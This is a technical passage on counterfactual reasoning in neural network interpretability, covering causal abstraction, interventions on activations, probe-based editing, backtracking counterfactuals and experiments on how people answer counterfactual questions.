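Distributed alignment search can find the subspace. Researchers first write down a simple algorithm they think the network carries out. For many pairs of prompts, they compute what the algorithm would output on one prompt if one of its internal variables had the value it takes on the other, the source prompt. Then they adjust the subspace by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network gives the same output after the corresponding swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, measured on pairs not used in this training.

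*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both show the same relation. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers yes if the two results agree. Suppose the base shows two circles followed by a star and a moon, so the answer is no. Replacing B₂ with its value from a source whose second pair matches changes the answer to yes. Geiger and several co-authors had earlier searched for B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on the task. After rotating the activation space, they found subspaces that played these roles, though no groups of individual neurons did.

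When network and algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm and i for an edit to the network. Let ω translate edits of the network into edits of the algorithm, and let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's. The requirement is that, for every i,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

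Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and then running the algorithm.

This test is much more demanding than measuring a probe's accuracy. It also gives meaning to the idea that a state can be wrong, which must be possible if the state is a belief. If the second pair matches and an experimenter sets B₂ to "different", B₂ misrepresents the pair, and that error makes the answer wrong.

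### Keeping the same dice

So far the output has been a single number or a yes. When a language model writes text, Morgenbesser's puzzle about the coin applies again. If researchers edit the model and ask for a sentence again, the new sentence will probably differ from the old one, but it would probably have differed without the edit too. To find out what the model would have written with the edit, they have to reuse the same random draws.

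Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this by separating the draws from the rest of the computation. A model gives every possible next token w a score ℓ(w), and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If we add an independent random number u(w) to each score and pick the token with the highest total,

next token = the w that maximises ℓ(w) + u(w),

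then each token comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, provided that the random numbers follow a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. All the chance is now in the numbers u(w), which become part of the background conditions.

Suppose "yes" has a score of 1.0 and "no" a score of 0.5, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.4. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the model writes "yes". If an edit lowers the score of "yes" to 0.8, its total is 1.0 and the model would still have written "yes", but if the score drops to 0.6, the total is 0.8 and the model would have written "no".

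Usually nobody has recorded the random numbers used to generate a text, so Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the text. For each position, they sample random numbers that would have produced the observed token, which is Pearl's abduction step. They then edit the model and generate the text again with the same numbers.

The method assumes a particular sampling mechanism. A program could instead draw one random number and look up where it falls in a list of cumulative probabilities. Each token would come up just as often, but the counterfactual tokens could be different. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from output frequencies, with or without interventions, which mechanism is right. They defend their choice because it is simple and has long been used in models of human decision-making.

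Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether popular edits to a model change only what they should. One technique, MEMIT, alters a single fact by rewriting a small part of a model's weights. They used it on GPT2-XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and, separately, koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also tested steering vectors for honesty and gender, and the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For each edit, they had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, most of them unrelated to the edit, and then generated the counterfactual continuations. An edit with no side effects would have left nearly all the continuations unchanged. MEMIT came closest, but its continuations still differed from the originals by 10% to 15% in edit distance, a measure of how much one text must change to become the other. This figure overstates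 the number of separate effects, since one changed word alters the context for every word after it.

They also looked at 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions put it in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one original, a Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308, and in the counterfactual Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. This may be because the edit was clumsy or because the model associates Rome with popes. Either way, a researcher who called the counterfactual "what the model would have said if it had believed that the Louvre was in Rome" would be describing the effects of more than one change.

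### Interventions as a closeness ordering

We could also describe an intervention in terms of the similarity account. The closest alternative then keeps the background conditions, breaks the rule for the variable that the antecedent mentions, and obeys every other rule. In 1998 Pearl and David Galles claimed that acyclic causal models, in which no variable depends on itself, place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those that Lewis's theory already imposes. Joseph Halpern later examined the claim and found that these models correspond to a subclass of Lewis's orderings. Halpern and Pass restate the result by saying that any ordering in which the closest states obey the model's equations, and keep the background conditions unless the antecedent says otherwise, agrees with the causal model on every counterfactual whose antecedent gives definite values to particular variables.

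For antecedents such as "Y = 3", then, the two accounts can agree about logic, but they get the ordering from different sources. Lewis had to fit his ranking to his judgements, whereas in a causal model the equations determine the ordering, and a neural network's code contains those equations.

The match fails when the antecedent doesn't specify an exact value. Halpern and Pass give an example with two variables, X and Y, which can each be 0, 1 or 2. The rule is Y = X, and X is actually 0. Pearl's theory doesn't determine what Y would have been if X had not been 0, because "not 0" isn't a value we can assign to X. Halpern and Pass try an extension in which a counterfactual is true if *some* assignment of values that fits the antecedent makes the consequent true. It is then true both that Y would have been 1 and that Y would have been 2. No closeness ordering allows both, and Halpern and Pass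 call the extension somewhat ad hoc.

### One antecedent, many interventions

"Had the network not believed p" is an antecedent of this indefinite kind. A network that does not believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia might believe that it isn't, or might have no view, and the difference can change its answer. In the small network, X and u_Z cancel out when we set Y directly, so Z always equals Y. Suppose that Y above 1 counts as believing the statement, Y below −1 as disbelieving it, and anything between as having no view, and that the network answers "yes" whenever Z is positive. If it had disbelieved the statement, with Y at −2, it would have answered "no". If it had had no view, it would have answered "yes" with Y at 0.5 and "no" with Y at −0.5.

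Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, finds the same gap in ordinary language. Albert Einstein once said that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. To evaluate this by intervention, we would have to give Einstein another profession, but the antecedent doesn't specify which one. Requiring the consequent to hold under every way of making the antecedent true would avoid the choice, but it would also make Einstein's remark false, since one way of not being a physicist is to be a barber.

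People don't seem to choose the smallest change either. Lassiter discusses an experiment by Ivano Ciardelli, Linmin Zhang and Lucas Champollion in which a light is on whenever two switches are in the same position. Both switches start up, and participants judged a sentence saying that the light would be off if the switches were not both up. The smallest change is to move one switch, which would turn the light off. Yet most participants judged the sentence false or indeterminate, apparently because they also considered the case where both switches are down and the light is on.

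Lassiter proposes weighting the possible interventions by how probable they are, given what we know about the causes. Suppose a colonel has ordered two riflemen to shoot a prisoner, and both fired. Would the prisoner have died if they had not both fired? Lassiter assumes that the colonel had a 1% chance of withholding the order and that each rifleman had a 10% chance of failing to fire. The most likely alternative is then that only one of them fires, and the probability that the prisoner would still have died is about 90%. It would be lower if the colonel had been more likely to withhold the order.

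For the small network, we could look at all the prompts on which Y is 1 or less. If Y is above 0 on 60% of them, the probability that the network would still have answered "yes" is 0.6. This answer is definite, but it depends on the collection of prompts, just as Mahalanobis distance did. It also brings back facts about how a state would have come about, although the account was supposed to leave the state's causes alone.

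Even after we choose between disbelief and no view, many different activations correspond to each. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) described a similar problem in research on how total cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol is a sum of components, including LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which was thought to lower it. The instruction "raise total cholesterol by ten points" is therefore ambiguous, because its effect depends on which component goes up. A probe's reading is also a sum. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each activation, fixing the reading leaves 4,095 dimensions in which the activation can vary. The earlier probe computed r + 3s, where r was the real belief and s was a leftover feature. An experimenter can bring its reading to −1 with r = −1 and s = 0, which removes the belief, or with r = 2 and s = −1, which strengthens it.

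Causal abstraction offers a way to tell when the ambiguity is harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers concepts that a network stores in a block of several numbers, where many settings of the block can stand for the same value of the concept. The abstraction holds only if all the settings that stand for one value have the same effects at the level of concepts. If every activation that counts as "no view" led to the same answer, it wouldn't matter which one a researcher used. In the small network, 0.5 and −0.5 both count as "no view" but lead to different answers, so "no view" is too coarse to be a variable in a causal model of that network. Researchers can test for this problem by making the same change of belief in several ways and comparing the results.

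Zaghw and colleagues also work out which changes of coordinates preserve the meaning of an intervention. We can apply any reversible change of coordinates within a block, and we can move the numbers to new positions as long as we track which block each belongs to. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction built on those blocks.

The museum example shows what can go wrong when a description mixes blocks. If we set the museum feature to 1 and leave the café feature alone, the café stays closed. In the other coordinates, the second number is the difference between the café feature and the value predicted from the museum feature. If we leave *that* number alone, the café feature has to rise to 0.9, and the café opens. Both edits set the museum feature and change no other variable on the researcher's list. "Leave everything else alone" has no meaning until somebody has decided what the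 variables are, so an intervention avoids the choice of a metric only after that decision.

### Flipping a property and erasing it

Some editing methods flip a property to its opposite, which corresponds to disbelief, while others, such as amnesic probing, erase it, which corresponds to having no view. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two kinds of method in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The aim was to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

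To measure success, they trained separate validation probes that they did not use for editing. *Completeness* measures how close the probe's output for the targeted property is to the intended one. When the edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, completeness is the probability q that the probe assigns to "plural". When it is meant to erase number, the probe should assign equal probability to singular and plural, so completeness is 1 − 2|q − 0.5|, which is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0 when q is 0 or 1. *Selectivity* measures how little the probe's output for the other property changes, also on a scale from 0 to 1. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing therefore doesn't score well, even though it is perfectly selective.

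These were the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | flips, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | flips, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | flips, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | flips, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
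| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because they use the same classifiers. INLP removes the directions that the classifiers rely on, and AlterRep pushes the activation to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries. After INLP, the validation probe still favoured one grammatical number over the other with an average confidence of about 83%. BERT had chosen the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear flipping methods, which follow the probe's gradient much as Tucker and colleagues did, were more reliable than AlterRep, though no method was reliable in every layer.

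Canby and colleagues conclude that erasing may not be an effective way to study what a model uses. They suspect that the problem is the idea of erasure itself. Making "boy" plural gives "boys", but every English noun is singular or plural, so an activation with number erased corresponds to no sentence. The validation probes were not trained on such activations either, so their outputs on them may mean little. Low completeness could therefore reflect a failure of the probes as much as of the edits.

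Examples of a neutral state may be easier to find for beliefs than for grammar, because a network can meet a statement on which it has no view, such as one about the birthplace of a person who appears nowhere in its training data. Researchers could record activations on such statements and use them both as the target of an edit and as examples for the validation probes. They should not expect deleting a truth direction to produce the same state. The results for BERT cover one fairly small model and two properties with two values each, so they justify caution about erasing beliefs but do not measure how badly it works.

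### Alignments that fit any hypothesis

High interchange intervention accuracy is evidence that a network carries out a given algorithm, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much freedom the researchers had in matching the two. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations of the activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the search may use any reversible map, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. High accuracy is then no evidence for any particular algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.

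If an activation uniquely identifies the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be capable of producing the answer.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia language models on a task where a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps,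 but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify preferring linear maps on that basis.

Geiger and colleagues reply that the result does not undermine causal abstraction as an account of what it is for a network to implement an algorithm. Even a contorted map gives real control over the network, because the edits have the predicted effects. But they think such a map does not explain the network well. People who study a network nearly always want to know how it will behave on new inputs, and an alignment that uses states foreign to the way the network works is unlikely to help them predict this.

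The experiments give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues tested an alignment on names that hadn't occurred in its training, its accuracy was low. Researchers could run a similar check for beliefs by fitting an alignment on statements about cities and testing it on statements about animals or arithmetic. A map that had only memorised the right edits should fail on the new topics.

Allowing only linear maps, on the grounds that networks seem to store many concepts as directions, isn't safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this with a thought experiment in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and we add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. This neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and a second feature, which controls the verb, is −1 for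 singular and positive for plural. "The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1). If we use the formula for subspaces to give "the man" the value that "the woman" has along the direction halfway between these features, "the man" becomes (0, 2), and the verb changes from "is" to "are". By this test the model uses gender to decide whether a verb is plural, which is absurd. The swap has carried a difference in the unconnected gender neuron over to the feature that controls the verb. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search finds links of this kind in trained models too, in grammatical agreement and in the addition of two-digit numbers, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

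The gender case is easy to spot as spurious because everyone knows that "the woman" takes a singular verb. For belief, we have no such obvious fact to check against. Suppose a network has a leftover feature that registers whether a statement is true, and a separate feature that pushes its answer towards "true" or "false". On ordinary prompts the two nearly always agree. A swap that combined them would change the answers just as swapping a genuine belief would, even if the network never used the first feature to set the second.

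## Backtracking: keep the computation and change what led to it

An intervention overrides one of the small network's rules. The rule gives Y the value 2, and we overwrite it with 3. On the backtracking account, Y can be 3 only if the rules produce 3, so the prompt must have been different. We look for a prompt for which the rules give Y the value 3, and run the unmodified network on it.

People often reason this way about the past. Suppose a photon leaves point A and later reaches point B. If it had reached B sooner, it would have left A sooner, because nothing travels faster than light. Fisher (2016), in *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows*, points out that Lewis's ranking gives a different answer. A world where the photon leaves on time and briefly exceeds the speed of light matches our past perfectly, and a single photon breaking a law is only a small miracle, so that world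 counts as closer than one where the photon leaves early.

### The philosophical case for keeping the laws

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) illustrates the dilemma about determinism with a blink. Suppose that you did not blink a moment ago. If you had, either the laws of nature or the distant past would have been different. Lewis held that the laws would have been different, while Dorr, like Barry Loewer, holds that the distant past would have been.

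This seems to be a problem, because many ordinary judgements assume that the past would have been the same. For example, we might say that if John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months. That is true only if he would still have eaten breakfast on all the other days. Dorr replies that the past would have differed only in microscopic ways. According to our best deterministic theories of physics, a world can stay close to ours for any length of time if it starts out close enough. Small differences also tend to grow quickly. So among the worlds that obey our laws of physics and match ours almost exactly until a few seconds ago, there should be some where you blink.

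The argument against miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. Nobody gave Frank a glass of water at today's debate. Holding the exact past fixed implies that if somebody had, the law would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake, which is hard to believe. It also implies that Frank has a reason not to regret any foolish act, since his life's work would have been wrong if he had not done it.

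Some philosophers object that if the past would have been different had the present been different, then the present can cause the past. Dorr answers that Lewis's view faces the same objection. On that view, Nixon's extra neurons fire before he presses the button, so a short stretch of the past also depends on what happens later.

Some of this carries over to neural networks. If we want to know how a network behaves, a case where its computation went wrong may be the wrong case to look at. But the worry about Frank's career doesn't apply, because researchers who overwrite an activation break no law of nature. Dorr's reassurance about the past doesn't apply either. A prompt consists of whole tokens and has no microscopic details to adjust, so even the smallest change to it can affect a great deal of what the network computes.

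Eric Hiddleston's 2005 theory needs no physics. As Fisher presents it, we start from a causal model and consider only alternatives that obey all its rules. We prefer those that preserve the most of what does not depend on the antecedent and contain the fewest breaks. A break is a variable that changes even though nothing that made its actual value more likely has changed.

This theory explains why you would have won Morgenbesser's bet, the case that puzzled Lewis. Nothing before the toss made heads more likely than tails, so a different result would be an extra break, and the coin lands the same way in the closest alternative.

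If we count the small network's three inputs as variables, Hiddleston's rules leave two alternatives. We can change u_Y, which gives Z = 3, or change u_X, which gives Z = 4. Changing both would add an unnecessary break. Neither alternative is closer than the other, so it is true that Z would have been at least 3, but not that it would have been exactly 3.

Dorr agrees that context can call for a different reading, and uses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A person at a tenth-floor window above concrete can say that jumping would have been fatal. Because they are not suicidal, they can also say that they would have jumped only if there had been a safety net. Each claim seems fine on its own, but they cannot both be true on the same reading.

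James Woodward concludes that both kinds of counterfactual are legitimate. In a passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he calls them "just different, with different truth conditions". Backtracking suits diagnosis, where we ask what would have had to be different earlier for the outcome to be different. Intervention suits questions about whether one thing causes another.

Researchers ask both diagnostic and causal questions about language models. "What would have led the model to treat this statement as false?" is diagnostic, while the use question is causal. But backtracking is arguably also suited to the practical question of how a model will behave after its belief changes in the ordinary way, by reading something.

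### Calculating the answer

Von Kügelgen and colleagues worked out the first general mathematical version of the account. Before looking at any facts, researchers choose a *backtracking conditional* P_B(u\* | u), which gives the weight of each alternative set of background conditions u\* if the actual conditions are u. The calculation then has three steps.

1. *Cross-world abduction:* consider all pairs (u, u\*). Discard a pair if u would not have produced the observed facts, or if u\* would not make the antecedent true. Weight each remaining pair by P(u) × P_B(u\* | u).
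2. *Marginalisation:* for each u\*, add up the weights of all the pairs that contain it, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Every alternative now has a probability.
3. *Prediction:* run the unmodified model on the alternatives and see how probable each output is.

Pearl's procedure also has three steps, but its second step replaces a rule, and here every rule stays in place.

In the small network, the observed values fix the background conditions at u_X = 1, u_Y = 1 and u_Z = −1. For Y to be 3, the new values of u_X and u_Y must add up to 3, and infinitely many pairs do. Suppose that the backtracking conditional is a bell curve centred on the actual values, with variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z². If u_X rises by a, then u_Y must rise by 1 − a, and the weight of that combination is proportional to

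exp[−a² / 2σ_X² − (1 − a)² / 2σ_Y²].

This is largest when a/σ_X² = (1 − a)/σ_Y². If r = σ_X²/σ_Y² is the ratio of the two variances, the solution is a = r/(1 + r), which is also the average value of a. On average u_Z stays at −1, so the expected output is

Z = (1 + a) + 3 − 1 = 3 + r/(1 + r).

When r is close to 0, u_X hardly varies, and Z is about 3, as it was under intervention. When the two inputs vary equally, r is 1 and Z is 3.5. As r becomes large, nearly all the change falls on u_X, and Z approaches 4.

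So the backtracking account still needs a closeness ordering, but over prompts instead of activations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the weight of u\* could fall with its squared Mahalanobis distance from u, the same measure that the similarity account could apply to activations. Using it again requires choosing which prompts to estimate the covariance from.

Distance is not the only consideration. A string of gibberish might differ from the actual prompt by only a few characters, yet no user would ever type it. We could therefore also weight alternatives by their prior probability P(u\*), which measures how common they are. Von Kügelgen and colleagues combine the two:

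P_B(u\* | u) ∝ P(u\*)^α × exp[−β d(u\*, u)].

A larger α favours common prompts, and a larger β favours prompts close to the actual one. For the small network, suppose that the inputs are independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1 across prompts, and let d be half the squared Euclidean distance.

| Weighting | Average u_X, u_Y, u_Z | Expected Z |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only, u_X almost fixed | 1, 2, −1 | 3 |
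| Distance only, both equally free | 1.5, 1.5, −1 | 3.5 |
| Distance only, u_Y almost fixed | 2, 1, −1 | 4 |
| Distance and prior (α = β = 1) | 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 | 4 |
| Prior only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 4.5 |

In the last row, u_Z returns to its usual value of 0, although the antecedent is unrelated to it. With no weight on distance, the answer describes a typical prompt on which Y is 3, whatever prompt we started from. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this an extreme view.

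### Searching for another prompt

In a language model, u is the prompt, together with any random draws. (It can also include the training data, when the question is whether a belief follows the facts.) If f computes the activation from a prompt p, and a probe has weights w and constant b, the task is to

minimise d(p\*, p) subject to w·f(p\*) + b having the opposite sign.

This resembles the earlier search for the nearest activation that flips the probe, but it searches over prompts, so the network computes every activation.

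Suppose a user writes that yesterday was Sunday, today is Monday, and the museum closes on Mondays, then asks where to have lunch. The network treats "the museum is open today" as false and recommends a bakery. We look for the nearest prompt on which it treats the statement as true. Replacing "today is Monday" with "today is Tuesday" might give us such a prompt, and the network might then recommend the museum's café.

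Researchers do much the same by hand when they compare two prompts that differ in a word or two. To backtrack to another belief about the same statement, they have to change only the context, perhaps by adding a news report that parliament has moved before "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If they instead replace "Canberra" with "Melbourne", the probe's reading should flip because the statement is different, and the network's belief about the original may not have changed.

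"Nearest" must also be defined carefully, as work on explaining classifiers shows. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) describes a well-known method that looks for the smallest change to an input that would change a classifier's decision. For a rejected loan application, that change may include making the applicant younger and better educated. A later method instead measures the distance between the underlying causes of the original and changed inputs. Fatemi and colleagues add the two distances, weighting the second by a number λ.

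The museum prompt shows why both matter. Changing only "Monday" to "Tuesday" is the smaller edit, but it leaves yesterday as Sunday, so the prompt contradicts itself. If we instead suppose that the user wrote a day later, "Sunday" also becomes "Monday". That takes more editing, but it is the alternative that could have come about in an ordinary way.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that if every variable has its own separate input, and the observed values determine all the inputs, then one of the backtracking solutions always matches the interventional answer. In the small network, we find that solution by changing only u_Y.

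A language model has no such u_Y. All its activations come from the same prompt, and no part of the prompt affects only one belief. The word "Tuesday" changes what the network represents about the museum, but it could also change the lunch recommendation directly, because many restaurants close on Mondays. If the recommendation changes, we can't tell whether the museum belief or this direct effect was responsible.

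### When several backgrounds fit the same facts

Sometimes researchers do not know the background conditions. A log may contain only part of a conversation, and many different random draws could have produced the same text. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) addresses such cases with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost.

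They start from the distribution of backgrounds that fit the observed facts. Among all distributions over backgrounds that make the antecedent true, they choose the one that requires the smallest average squared movement of probability from the starting distribution. They prove that this is equivalent to moving each possible background to the nearest one where the antecedent holds.

Suppose a log of the small network records only that Y was 2 and u_Z was −1. Suppose also that two backgrounds are equally likely: u_X = 1 with u_Y = 1, or u_X = 0 with u_Y = 2. If Y had been 3, the first background (u_X, u_Y) would have moved to (1.5, 1.5), giving Z = 3.5, and the second to (0.5, 2.5), giving Z = 2.5. Z would therefore have been 3.5 or 2.5 with equal probability.

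Liu and colleagues also offer a version where the alternative inputs must be statistically independent of each other, as separate sources of noise would be. In the example, u_X and u_Y must add up to 3. Two independent quantities can have a constant sum only if neither varies, so all the probability must move to a single point. The point that requires the least change is (1, 2), which gives Z = 3 for certain. One of the paper's own examples likewise has two equally likely outcomes in the first version and one in the second.

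The first version seems better for language models, because the parts of a prompt are rarely independent. For example, a user who writes that today is Tuesday will usually not write that yesterday was Sunday.

Liu and colleagues proposed this approach partly because the earlier method depends so much on the choice of backtracking conditional. In one example, when they narrowed the conditional's bell curve, the average distance between actual and alternative backgrounds fell from about 2.57 to 0.15. Their rule removes that choice, but they acknowledge that minimising movement is also a modelling choice. Their method is also far from working on real prompts. Their largest test had ten variables, and the number of possible backgrounds can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

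### Antecedents with no solution

An intervention can always make its antecedent true, but backtracking counterfactuals "may have no solution if the antecedent is incompatible with the causal ...", as von Kügelgen and colleagues write. For example, if the causal law is Y = X, no background makes Y differ from X. Philosophers call a counterfactual with such an antecedent a counterlegal.

Questions about belief easily turn into counterlegals. Suppose we ask what the network would have answered if its belief at layer 20 had been different but everything at layer 19 had been the same. The network computes layer 20 from layer 19, so no prompt could bring this about. Researchers still have good reason to ask, because they want to separate the effect of the belief from the effects of what produced it. Steering raises the same difficulty, since under certain assumptions steered states provably differ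 from any state a prompt could produce.

Liu and colleagues checked how often this happens in three artificial causal models. They intervened on each model and tested whether its original rules could have produced the result. In the first model, the rules always could. In the second, they could for backgrounds with a total probability of about 88%. In the third, which had ten variables, they never could.

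A defender of backtracking may welcome this result. If no prompt could ever put a network in a certain state, its behavior in that state may matter little to anyone predicting what it will do for users. But this reply requires researchers to know that no such prompt exists, and a failed search is weak evidence of that, given how many prompts there are.

### A belief that shares a cause with the answer

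For the use question, the second limit is more serious. Liu and colleagues describe a factory where one stop signal halts two production lines, A and B. Both have stopped, and we ask whether line B would have kept running if line A had. If we intervene on line A, the signal is still on and line B stays halted. If we backtrack, line A could have kept running only if there had been no signal, so line B would have kept running too. The backtracking answer is reasonable, but line A has no effect on line B.

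Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If two causal models produce the same values for all their variables on every background, they give the same answer to every backtracking counterfactual, whatever the backtracking conditional. For example, suppose an input U determines X and Y, and both always equal U. U might set X, which then sets Y, or set Y, which then sets X, or set each separately. Every backtracking counterfactual has the same answer in all three cases.

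We can rewrite the small network to show the same thing. Since Y = X + u_Y, the rule Z = X + Y + u_Z gives the same output on every prompt as

Z = 2X + u_Y + u_Z.

In the rewritten network, the output no longer depends on Y, and the belief and the output only have causes in common. Backtracking still gives 3 + r/(1 + r). Intervention distinguishes the two networks, because setting Y to 3 gives Z = 3 in the original but leaves Z at 2 in the rewritten one.

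In the final layers of Huang and Chang's network, a probe could read the count of objects, although the network did not use the count there. If the researchers had backtracked to an image with a different number of objects, the probe's reading and the network's answer would usually both have changed. They could easily have concluded that the network was using the count in those layers.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept this limit and recommend backtracking as a complement to intervention. They also point out that backtracking requires less knowledge of the mechanism in between, because its results depend only on how the variables respond to the background. Someone who can read a probe but cannot edit activations can still use backtracking to find out which beliefs and answers occur together, though not whether the beliefs produce the answers.

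### Breaking as few rules as possible

Fisher's proposal combines the two approaches. If the antecedent is compatible with the laws, we backtrack as Hiddleston recommends. If it isn't, we give up as little of the laws as we can and then backtrack using the rest.

In an old example, Mr D'Arcy and Elizabeth quarrelled yesterday, and she is still angry. He is too proud to ask her for a favour after a quarrel. Hiddleston's theory implies that if he had asked for one this morning, there would have been no quarrel and she would have granted it. But suppose he had asked despite the quarrel. No such alternative obeys all the rules, so on Hiddleston's theory every claim about what would have followed is trivially true, including both that she would have granted the favour and that she would have refused it. Fisher's theory drops the rule about D'Arcy's pride and keeps the rule about how Elizabeth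 responds, so it implies that she would have refused.

For the small network, we can now ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3 while X and the three inputs stayed the same. We only have to break the rule for Y, and Z is then 3 in the original network and 2 in the rewritten one. This handles antecedents without solutions and distinguishes a belief that causes the output from one that only shares causes with it.

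The second benefit depends on how the antecedent is worded. If we say only that Y had been 3, some prompt makes that true without breaking any rule, and the two networks look the same again. If we add that the prompt stayed the same but don't mention X, either the rule for X or the rule for Y could break, and Z in the original network could be 4 or 3. Researchers therefore have to say exactly what stayed fixed, as they do when they choose an intervention.

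They also have to decide what counts as one rule. Fisher imagines a bomb between two straw huts that cannot withstand the blast. If the bomb had gone off and the first hut had miraculously survived, the second would still have been destroyed. But if we write the law as one sentence about both huts and delete it, nothing follows about the second hut. Fisher therefore ties the laws to the arrows of the causal graph and compares what the surviving laws entail. A layer of a neural network computes thousands of features in one operation, so someone has to divide it into rules before the proposal applies.

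In another of Fisher's examples, a working flashlight would have lit up if I had switched it on, but not if I had also removed the batteries. Intervention can miss this dependence, because making the light come on by intervention cuts it off from the batteries, and it stays lit without them. Similarly, if researchers set an activation to a fixed value and then add contrary evidence to the prompt, the activation cannot respond, whereas a belief that the network reached by reading the prompt still can.

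In an appendix, von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a different way to combine the approaches. They give each variable a switch. The variable follows its rule when the switch is in its normal position, and takes a value set from outside when the switch is in any other position. The backtracking conditional then assigns weights to flipped switches as well as to changed inputs. Leaving every switch in its normal position gives backtracking, and flipping one switch while holding the inputs fixed gives an intervention. For cases between these two, researchers must decide how heavily to weigh a broken rule relative to a changed prompt, a choice the similarity account also left open.

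### How people answer such questions

If ordinary speakers always read counterfactuals in one way, that might seem a reason to prefer that reading. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether people backtrack, and Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, in *Back on track* (2013), suspected that the order of the questions was responsible. They showed 320 people diagrams of a simple device in which component A operates B and C, which operate D. In one version, all four components were running, and either B or C was enough to run D. Participants were asked whether A, C and D would have operated if B had not.

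On Pearl's theory, A, C and D would still have operated. On Hiddleston's, B could have stopped only if A had, so C and D would have stopped too. Half the participants answered about the cause, A, first, and the other half about the effect, D, first. The table shows how many people gave the answers each theory predicts.

| First question | Matches Hiddleston | Matches Pearl | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
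| About the cause | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| About the effect | 15 | 68 | 77 |

People backtracked more often when they had to think about the cause first, but about half of each group did not fit either theory. In work that Gerstenberg and colleagues discuss, people backtracked less when they read that a component had "failed" rather than "not operated", perhaps because "failed" suggests a fault in the component itself.

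*Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the same 320 people, comparing models that backtrack with models that intervene. Some versions also included the assumption that people often treat their earlier answers as established when they answer the next question. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower numbers mean a better fit. Random guessing scored 665.4.

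| | Uses earlier answers | Ignores earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 502.0 | 572.9 |
| Intervention | 574.7 | 612.6 |

Backtracking fitted better in both columns, and the advantage remained when Navarre and colleagues tested the models on conditions they had not used for fitting. They suggest this is because people may always backtrack, but often only as far as a hidden cause. Someone who says that A would still have operated may be imagining a fault in the connection between A and B, which leads to the same answer as imagining an intervention.

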